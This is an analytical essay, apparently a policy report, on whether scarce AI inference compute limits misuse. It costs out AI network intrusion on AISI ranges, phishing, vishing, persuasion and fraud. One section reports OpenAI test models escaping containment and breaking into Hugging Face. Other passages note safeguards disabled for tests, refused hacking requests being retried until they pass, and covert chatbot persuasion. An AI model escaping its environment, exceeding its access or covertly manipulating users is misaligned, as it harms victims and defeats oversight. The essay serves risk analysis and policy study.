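How much this matters depends on the size of the operation. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reports that in May 2026 the limit for Opus models in the lowest tier of Anthropic's paid API rose from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens per minute. A typical request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens, so the old limit allowed roughly one request a minute and the new one allows 20 (more, if text that the provider has already cached doesn't count). If an agent makes two requests a minute, one account can now run ten agents. A campaign with 10,000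 agents would need 1,000 accounts today and would have needed nearly 17,000 under the old limit.

A per-account quota does almost nothing to stop a crime that ten agents can commit. It makes a very large campaign harder to run, since a thousand accounts need a thousand sets of payment details and the provider may notice that they behave alike. Criminals can get around some of this with stolen accounts. Quotas most reliably limit customers who follow the terms of service and use only one account.

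Many quotas are also less strict than they seem, because customers can pay to exceed them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, people on the basic Pro plan can use the Fable models through pay-as-you-go credits. For them, a shortage of capacity means paying for access, and someone with a sixtyfold margin will pay.

Once capacity arrives, companies have no reason to keep whatever protection quotas give. When Anthropic had new chips to fill, it raised the lowest tier's limit almost seventeenfold in one day. A company that wanted quotas to hinder crime would tie them to verified people and keep them even when chips were plentiful, which would make them a security policy rather than a result of scarcity.

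### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case, since for two months most people couldn't use it at any price. Anthropic unveiled the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the first. If a lack of chips kept Mythos away from criminals, this is a striking example of scarce compute limiting harm.

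There is some evidence that limited compute was one reason Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Drafts of the announcement that leaked in March, quoted by The Decoder, called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release. They also gave cybersecurity risk as a reason to start with a small group. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had access, the White House objected over both compute and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The security expert Bruce Schneier also thought Anthropic might not have enough to share Mythos widely, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article.

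An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Less than a week later, the company announced the SpaceX deal, and Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes it as struggling to meet developers' needs at the time. Still, it is believable that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 70 more organisations. Suppose each of them ran 100 agents around the clock, on a model ten times as expensive to run as Kimi K2.6. By Epoch AI's estimate for requests of 25,000 tokens, a Blackwell rack could then run about 360 agents, so all 7,000 would fit on 20 racks, or about 1,400 chips. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips, though many are probably older types. A chip shortage may well have added to the delay in serving millions of subscribers.

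Anthropic's releases on 9 June are more informative than anyone's statements. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its approved partners. The Free Press Journal says they are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5's safeguards block answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and usually pass the request to a weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in those safeguards.

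So Anthropic had found enough chips to offer the model to everyone, but it still held back the less guarded version. It did the same in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to Glasswing partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The two versions should take about the same compute per token, so a lack of compute can't explain why only one is public. OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that compute wasn't the reason. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that OpenAI limited the release of a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though it had considerably more compute than Anthropic.

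A restriction caused by scarce compute would end for attackers and defenders alike as more chips arrived or the model needed less compute to run. A security restriction can outlast the shortage and exclude even a criminal with plenty of money, but it works only while the company wants to keep it and no competitor offers the same abilities without one. From June onwards, at least, Mythos is an example of a company deliberately refusing access, so it gives little support to the premise that scarcity itself keeps out harmful users.

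Scarcity may have made the refusal easier, because a company that can't serve all its customers gives up little revenue by turning some away. Leicht argues that compute shortages, security worries and government involvement reinforce one another, and therefore expects access to the best models to stay scarce and selective. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work, according to a risk report it wrote.

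### Defenders need the same chips

A shortage that slowed attackers could leave the world no safer if it slowed defenders as much. Software companies use inference to search their code for flaws, write patches and test them. Mythos Preview, for instance, found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Security teams use inference to reconstruct what an intruder did, and AI companies use it to watch for misuse of their own models.

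Misuse classifiers once took a good deal of compute. These models read users' requests and the answers to them, and block dangerous exchanges. They have to check all the traffic to catch the small part that is dangerous. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute that inference required. On a fixed set of chips, that means serving about a fifth fewer users, so a company whose customers are complaining about limits would be tempted to do without the classifiers. A year later Anthropic published a redesign in which a check that uses very little compute screens every exchange, and a fuller classifier looks only at the suspicious ones. This cut the extra compute to about 1%, so a company that is short of chips now gains almost nothing by switching its classifiers off.

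Scarce inference compute could hurt defenders more than attackers when both are searching software for flaws. Suppose a hospital group runs 200 programs, and a thorough AI search of one program costs $500. The group has to check them all, which costs $100,000. An attacker can start with one program for $500 and, though they may have to search several, can stop at the first usable flaw. If the price of inference rises by half, the hospital group's bill goes up by $50,000 and the cost of the attacker's first search by $250. The search also brings the hospitals no income, so it is easy to cut from a fixed budget.

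Defenders also can't delay their response to an attack. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on hardware it controlled. An AI company can do that at short notice, but a hospital would have had to find chips to rent during the attack, and the on-demand market had sold out a few months earlier.

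However, defenders as a group are much richer than attackers, and they got access to Mythos first. The Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the US National Security Agency. Defenders can also share the work. If the hospital group's 200 programs are commercial products with 1,000 customers each, the makers can search each program once, which costs 50 cents per customer, or $100 per customer for all 200. If the price rises by half, each customer's share rises by $50. The attacker also has to find a flaw that the makers missed.

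This seems right for widely used software from companies that can afford to maintain it. It is much less reassuring for a program written for a single hospital, or for machines that nobody patches. Leicht describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments finding only American corporations on the list of Mythos partners, and the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add 70 organisations. A shortage of inference therefore probably widens the gap between well-defended and badly defended targets, and most criminals can choose to attack the badly defended ones.

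## What it costs an AI to break into a computer network

An attacker with many badly defended targets still has to pay for the computing each attempt uses. The scarcity argument's first premise is that serious harm takes a lot of computing. Computer intrusion is the best test of this premise because testers have run the same attacks many times and recorded what they spent.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

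The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, which imitates the internal network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices.

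OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the test network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a success at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra therefore cost roughly $11 an hour, which is less than the British minimum wage.

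Since every run succeeded, the cost per success is the same as the average cost per run. That average could be somewhat above the $168 median, because a few long runs would raise it without moving the median. Twelve runs is also a small sample, and a model that succeeded only 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where a human attacker would be after first getting into the network. On the other hand, the network had no cloud services and no real users, who are often the easiest way in, and the models had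 no internet access.

### Bigger budgets, harder networks

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network used to test attacks, modeled on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Eight months earlier, no model had finished even an easy range. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial control systems range that no earlier model had finished,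 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Each attempt at these ranges could use up to 100 million tokens, and in April Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had reported the same pattern on shorter tasks, based on joint work with Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models. Each time AISI doubled the number of tokens a model could use, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

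At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost AISI around $10 and the most expensive one less than $60. This is well below the number of tokens multiplied by the list price, presumably because most of the tokens were earlier text that the provider had already cached. Irregular's runs mostly cost between $1 and $20, though a few hard ones approached $100.

The number of tokens per attempt matters less to some attackers than to others. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Counting failures, each success takes up to 40 million tokens on average with the smaller budget and up to 167 million with the larger one. A criminal who doesn't care which company they break into might therefore do better with many short attempts on different networks. Someone who wants a particular, difficult target can't spread their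 attempts this way. On hard tasks, AISI and Irregular found that very short attempts almost never worked, so cost per success fell as the budget grew, and rose again only once the extra tokens were mostly used on runs that would fail anyway.

Long operations need far more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, compares the number of tokens agents used on tasks with the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take the person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. The Last Ones fits this pattern fairly well, since no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

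At the prices AISI paid in March, a billion tokens would cost very roughly $200 to $1,200. If a week of expert work takes a billion tokens, a campaign equal to ten experts working for a year would cost between $100,000 and $600,000. So the first premise holds for some attacks, at least in the sense that a small-time criminal couldn't pay for them. But the experts' salaries would cost more than the tokens, so governments and large gangs that can already afford the people can afford the tokens.

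### When more money doesn't help

A model may fail to break into a network because it ran out of budget, or because it couldn't succeed on any budget. Scarce, expensive inference can stop an attack only in the first case, where the attacker can't afford enough tokens.

To find out whether compute or ability is limiting a model, testers can raise its compute budget and see whether it keeps improving. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at five models on The Last Ones. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress well before it had used 100 million tokens, and they concluded that it had probably reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps. The other three were still improving at the end, so a compute shortage would mainly have held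 back those models.

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have failed on Zero Energy because it lacked the capability, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The results do show that models can become able to break into a network with little warning. In July, OpenAI's newest public model couldn't get into this network under AISI's conditions. By mid-November, its successors could do it, first for $429 and then, with GPT-6.2 Astra, for $168. If inference had cost ten times as much all year, the break-in would have cost $1,680 with GPT-6.2 Astra, an amount most companies worth attacking could lose in an hour of downtime.

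In AISI's later work on narrow cyber tasks, which test single skills, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours to 14. A government that tested models only with small budgets would therefore underestimate how dangerous they are in the hands of anyone willing to spend $60.

### The price of original research

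Finding an unknown weakness can cost much more than using a known one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had been reviewing it for two years. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from an Anthropic researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field. The work cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

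For HAWK's smallest key size, the attack reduces the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

A second search also cost about $100,000. It targeted AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Claude wrote a billion tokens over roughly a week and improved on the best known attack by a factor of 200 to 800, but the new attack is still far too slow to use. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. If an attack runs on an ordinary computer, as the one on HAWK does, an attacker can skip some of that checking by trying it.

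These figures cover two searches that worked. Anthropic also describes searches on other ciphers that found only small improvements, and a proper cost per success would include the money spent on those.

The first premise has some force here. $100,000 would pay for about 600 break-ins at the Zero Energy price, and a 50% rise in the price of inference would add $50,000 to the cost of a project like HAWK. That could stop an amateur or a small gang. It is less of an obstacle for anyone who expects to use the result repeatedly, because the research has to be done only once. If a flaw costs $100,000 to find and is used against a thousand victims, it adds $100 to the cost of attacking each of them.

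Most unknown flaws are also much easier to find than a weakness in a well-studied cipher. In Zero Energy, the Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", testing hypotheses and building their own tools, and the $168 includes that work. It is harder to estimate a price per flaw for large-scale searches of real software. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an initiative worth over $100 million. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Dividing $100 million by that count gives about $65,000 per flaw, but this is only a rough sense of scale, because Glasswing didn't spend all its money on that month's flaws and other people found some of them.

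### Attacks on real networks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made the main decisions. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and closing the accounts.

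At the rates AISI paid the following March, an attempt using 100 million tokens would have cost roughly $20 to $120, so one such attempt on each of the 30 targets would have cost $600 to $3,600. The real campaign may have used many times more tokens, but even a hundred times as much, $60,000 to $360,000, is a small sum for an intelligence service.

The campaign also suggests that people can help a model past steps it can't complete alone. Sonnet 4.5, released later that September, couldn't finish The Last Ones on its own at any budget AISI tried. The spies got into some real networks with a model no newer than Sonnet 4.5, presumably because human operators took over where the model got stuck.

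OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without a person directing the attack. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their hacking tests. By 11 July they were running their own commands on its servers, and eventually on 41 of the machines that handle its datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access in several groups of servers. The intrusion continued until 13 July. An experimental model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

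Hugging Face is a real company, with real users and people who respond to attacks, so the breach includes some of what Zero Energy left out. Its staff discovered the intrusion only after the agents had copied private code and data, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own models to the breach until 20 July.

If 100 agents had worked on this around the clock from 8 to 13 July, at the $11 an hour that GPT-6.2 Astra cost in AISI's test, the total would have been about $130,000. Ten agents would have cost about $13,000. OpenAI would never have compared either figure with the value of the attack, because it had paid for the computing to test its models and the attack was an accident. The year's chip shortage did not slow agents that were already running on an AI company's own hardware.

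### How far the price would have to rise

Criminals have to compare cost with income. In an oversimplified example that leaves out defenders, failed attempts and human work, each attack costs $168, all of it for inference, and brings in $10,000. The price of inference would have to rise about sixtyfold before these attacks stopped making money.

Active defenders are the hardest of these factors to account for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of tests of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. In tests of evading detection, it scored 52%, only one point above GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't measure how often a real security team would stop an attack, but models seem to be improving faster at getting in than at staying hidden. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's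 abilities didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the price of inference is irrelevant for those.

A break-in also earns no money by itself. Somebody has to work out what the stolen data is worth, negotiate a ransom or find a buyer, and launder the money. The Zero Energy models started with some access, so a fair estimate should include the cost of getting that access, which criminals often buy from one another.

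The table adds these corrections one at a time. Only the $168 is a measurement, and the other amounts are guesses chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Left for inference, per attempt | Break-even price, relative to today's |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds and brings in $10,000 | $10,000 | 60 times |
| Defenders stop half the attempts | $5,000 | 30 times |
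| Each success needs $4,000 of human work | $3,000 | 18 times |
| Each attempt needs a foothold costing $1,000 | $2,000 | 12 times |
| Defenders stop nine attempts in ten | –$400 | Unprofitable even if inference is free |

Under the last set of assumptions, the attack isn't worthwhile even with cheap inference, and under the others it remains worthwhile even when inference is moderately expensive. The price of inference matters only in a narrow range of success rates between these cases. Because the attacker must also pay for the foothold and the human work, the attack loses money even if inference is free when fewer than about 16.7% of attempts succeed. At today's inference price, it makes money when more than 19.5% succeed. Raising that price by half, a larger increase than any AI customers faced in 2026, would raise the break-even rate to 20.9% and so stop only attackers whose success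 rate is between 19.5% and 20.9%.

The price matters even less when victims are richer. If a success brings in $100,000, an attacker who fails nine times out of ten can afford about 51 times today's price. The human work could also get cheaper as agents take over some of the negotiating and data sorting. The foothold might get cheaper too, once models can reliably break in from outside.

The strongest objection to using the $168 figure is that no company sells hacking to the public at that price. OpenAI restricts the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals to approved security users. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals aren't random, and an account that keeps asking is likely to attract attention. If refusals were random and an attacker could repeat each request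 until it got through, each would take about 12 tries, and an attack would cost at most $2,000. An attacker could also wait for an open-weight model, since the best of these are only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skill, by Epoch AI's measure. Safeguards and the wait for open-weight models hold some attackers back, but neither has much to do with the price of inference.

### What a poll of two thousand people can miss

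If breaking into networks has become so cheap, there should be some sign of it outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, based on polls that Epoch AI ran with the survey company Ipsos in June and September 2026. Sceptics also note that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

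This is real evidence against a sudden, very large wave of attacks on ordinary people, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Epoch AI's polls had 2,021 respondents in March 2026 and 2,015 in October. Suppose the June and September polls were about the same size, and one adult in ten reported an incident in June. With simple random samples, the 90% margin of error on the change between those two polls would be about 1.6 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 11.5% would be within that margin, although it would mean about four million more American adults had an incident to report. The real margin is probably a little wider, because weighting the answers to match the population makes a sample less precise.

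A survey of adults is also a poor way to find out about attacks on organisations. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon that covered more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. If that number doubled, a survey might not show it, because many of the people whose data was stolen would hear about it months later or not at all. Someone whose employer lost a week's work to an intrusion might not count it as something that had happened to them. A poll of any size would miss the espionage campaign of 2025, which had about 30 targets.

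Timing is another problem, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after the September poll, and criminals usually need time to build new tools into their business. Defenders were also active over the summer. The jump in published flaws in June means software makers were learning about weaknesses they could fix, although customers still had to install the repairs.

Even if there was no increase, expensive inference is unlikely to be the reason, because in the spring AISI could run an attempt on a hard hacking task for about $10. The safeguards on public models, the difficulty of staying hidden and the shortage of people who can turn access into money all seem more likely to have held criminals back.

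## Fraud, persuasion and dangerous advice

A model can write a fraudulent email in seconds, whereas breaking into a network takes a very capable model hours. But most people who receive the email will ignore it. Fraud and propaganda do more harm the more people they reach, and each extra message or conversation uses more inference. Advice on making a weapon is different, because one good answer may be enough. Scarce inference compute should therefore limit fraud and propaganda more than dangerous advice, if it limits either.

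### Emails and phone calls

The cost of a tailored phishing email depends on how much effort the sender puts into it. *SpearBot* (2024) describes a system in which one model drafts an email for a particular person and a second checks whether it looks suspicious. Each finished email took about 6,400 to 7,600 tokens, or 13 to 15 cents at the GPT-4 prices of the time. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of an email based on the target's social media posts at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. That looks a little low, since at its quoted output price of $30 per million tokens, 0.4 cents buys about 100 words and leaves nothing to cover the prompt. But even its most expensive setup cost less than a cent per email.

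The labour of building such a system can cost more than running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its phishing tool took about 260 hours to develop. It estimates that AI becomes more profitable than human experts on low foreign wages at around 5,000 targets. At $10 an hour, the development time would cost 52 cents for each of those targets, several times SpearBot's token cost.

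Phone calls cost more, mainly because they need speech synthesis. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an automated caller, ViKing, on 240 people playing a company secretary who held made-up secrets. Of the 60 people given no warning about protecting information, 46 gave a secret away, as did 20 of the 60 given the most explicit warnings. A call would cost an attacker about 39 cents, or between 51 cents and $1.16 per success. Speech synthesis made up 72% of the cost, so doubling the price of the language model would raise the total by 28% at most.

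People may guard a fictional password less carefully than their own savings. Most participants said afterwards that they had realised they were talking to an AI, either at once or after a few exchanges. Even if real targets were a hundred times harder to fool than the most heavily warned group, each success would cost the scammer $116. For comparison, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) cites an official estimate that phone scams target up to 17.6 million Americans a year and cost society up to $40 billion, or about $2,300 per person targeted.

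### Past campaigns, counted in tokens

Puri based his estimate that ten second-hand chips would be enough on well-known campaigns, breaking each into the texts, images and sound it would need. He measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each item took on a single Nvidia V100, then simulated campaigns and models of different sizes. Finally, he raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims.

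In one case, a 2015 fraud, criminals impersonated employees of the network equipment maker Ubiquiti and took more than $46 million. Puri assumed up to 25,000 texts of up to 500 tokens each, or 12.5 million tokens. At $50 per million, the output price of Claude Fable 5, those tokens would cost $625, or $6,250 with the tenfold margin. In another case, a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 divisive messages around the Brexit referendum. The upper estimate for those messages is 10 million tokens, which would cost $500 before the margin.

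These are costs per campaign, which may be far below the cost per success. Puri chose campaigns that became famous, and for each fraud like the one against Ubiquiti there may have been hundreds of attempts that earned nothing. The Ubiquiti simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts used in the fraud. Puri says the Brexit network is thought to have influenced the vote, but it is hard to measure how many votes its 65,000 tweets changed. Still, if only one attempt in a hundred worked on the scale of Ubiquiti, the tokens would cost $625,000 per success at the high estimate, a little over 1% of the amount stolen.

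### What it costs to change a mind

The effect is much better measured for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

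In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved them by 8.3 points, and ordinary people by 4.7. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

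The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and about 6.5 replies per conversation, or around 2,550 tokens. It would also have to process perhaps 8,000 tokens of earlier conversation. At Fable 5's prices ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), each conversation would cost about 21 cents. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or £33 for 14 minutes, so the AI had nearly twice the effect for well under a hundredth of the cost.

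Most of those tokens weren't necessary. Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to the message length and writing speed of the debaters. Its conversations then came to about 470 tokens, less than a fifth as many, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to roughly 9.7. So the short version used about 50 tokens per point of opinion change and the full version about 180. (The short version also had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply, which may explain some of the loss.)

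*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and found that roughly halving the AI's words did not detectably weaken the effect. The shortened version kept about two thirds of its factual claims, whereas the AI in the other experiment kept only a third. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. A propagandist short of tokens could therefore cut filler before factual claims and lose very little persuasive effect.

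Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A lasting point of opinion change therefore cost about 11 cents, which is still very little. The decay matters even less for fraud, because a scammer only needs the victim to believe the story until the money is sent.

However, the participants had agreed to talk and were paid for their time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

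Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the covert chatbot wrote ten replies of 400 tokens a day, it produced 224,000 tokens over the eight weeks. That is nearly 90 times as many as one conversation in the Hackenburg experiments, but the covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation in this study.

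Answering users' own questions would have used nearly all of those tokens, so a company that already runs a popular chatbot would pay almost nothing extra for the covert arguments. An outsider would first have to build a chatbot that people wanted to use for eight weeks. A one-point change also matters if it holds across a hundred million users, since that is a million people. But this kind of influence mainly requires an audience, which buying more tokens doesn't provide.

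### A million fraudulent conversations

Suppose a gang uses a model to hold a million text conversations with potential victims. In each conversation, the model writes 2,500 tokens and rereads 7,500. Each victim who pays loses $500. The table compares Fable 5's prices with those of a hypothetical model that costs a tenth as much.

| Price per million tokens, in / out | Inference bill | Victims needed to cover it |
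|---|---|---|
| $1 / $5 | $20,000 | 40 |
| The same, doubled | $40,000 | 80 |
| $10 / $50 | $200,000 | 400 |
| The same, doubled | $400,000 | 800 |

If one conversation in a thousand succeeds, the gang takes $500,000. Doubling the price of the expensive frontier model cuts what is left after paying for inference from $300,000 to $100,000, which could make the fraud unprofitable once the gang has paid its other costs. With the cheap model, the same doubling only cuts it from $480,000 to $460,000. A price rise would therefore give the gang a strong reason to switch to the cheap model, but much less reason to stop. The frontier model would have to be a lot better at fraud to be worth the extra money.

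People could do this work too. At 14 minutes each, a million conversations would keep about 117 people busy for a year. Spending the AI's $200,000 on their wages instead would pay them 86 cents an hour, or $3.43 if each person handled four chats at once. If the AI cost twice as much, the $3.43 would rise to nearly $7, so a gang with very cheap labour might prefer people to the most expensive models.

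The physical supply of chips hardly matters here, because one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could generate all 2.5 billion output tokens in under two hours.

Price is more likely to limit scams that depend on long relationships. Suppose a model running a romance scam sends each target 50 short replies a day for three months, and rereads 20,000 tokens of history before each reply. At Fable 5's prices, the output would cost about $22 per target and the rereading $900. If one target in twenty hands over $5,000, the average target brings in $250, so the scam loses money. But if the model kept a 2,000-token summary instead of the full history, the total cost would fall to about $112 per target and the scam would be profitable. Lower prices for rereading cached text would also reduce the cost.

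Expensive inference could also stop scammers from tailoring the lowest-value spam to each recipient, since each message brings in only a small fraction of a cent. They would still send generic spam, because one text copied a million times needs almost no inference.

### Getting people to answer

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a political message from accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, and models do well on that measure. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, across 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

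Getting people to reply is harder than generating the messages. During the American midterm elections of 2026, some campaigns used AI to text voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters who got a text replied. At that rate, a gang that wanted a million conversations would have to text about 59 million people. At one cent per text, that would cost $590,000, nearly three times the inference bill at Fable 5's prices and about thirty times the bill with the cheap model.

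Paying people to listen also costs more than producing the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, while the AI's side of the conversation cost less than 20 pence. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. At 21 cents each, the same money would have bought about 890 million conversations, more than three for every American adult, but the campaigns lacked people willing to have them.

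Tadepalli gives some evidence that AI persuasion has had little effect outside experiments. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations covered five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also says Republican groups placed about 90% of the AI advertising in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. The poll comparison is weak, because many things can cause a polling error and it concerns advertisements rather than conversations. The influence operations are better evidence, though a successful one would be less likely to appear in a report.

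Fraudsters have to get past filters and identity checks before anyone sees their messages, and then they have to collect the money. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* explains that a caller needs the username, password and two-factor code to empty a bank account, and then has to make the transfer. The bank can interrupt this at several points. If moving the money cost a fifth of the $500,000 takings in the example above, the fraudsters would spend $100,000 on it, five times the inference bill with the cheap model.

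People's attention almost certainly limits political persuasion long before inference compute does. For fraud, it is harder to say whether attention, message delivery or collecting payment is the first limit, but inference usually costs less than any of the three. Scarce compute can still curb the least profitable schemes, whose margins are thinner than those of most legitimate customers.

### When one answer is enough

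Someone who wants help with a biological or chemical weapon doesn't need to reach anybody. Suppose they ask 100 questions a day, and each time the model reads 20,000 tokens of earlier discussion and writes 2,000. A year of this heavy use would cost about $11,000 at Fable 5's prices. Anyone who can equip a laboratory and pay an assistant could afford that, even if prices doubled. A usage limit doesn't help much either, because one person's questions can fit within an ordinary customer's allowance.

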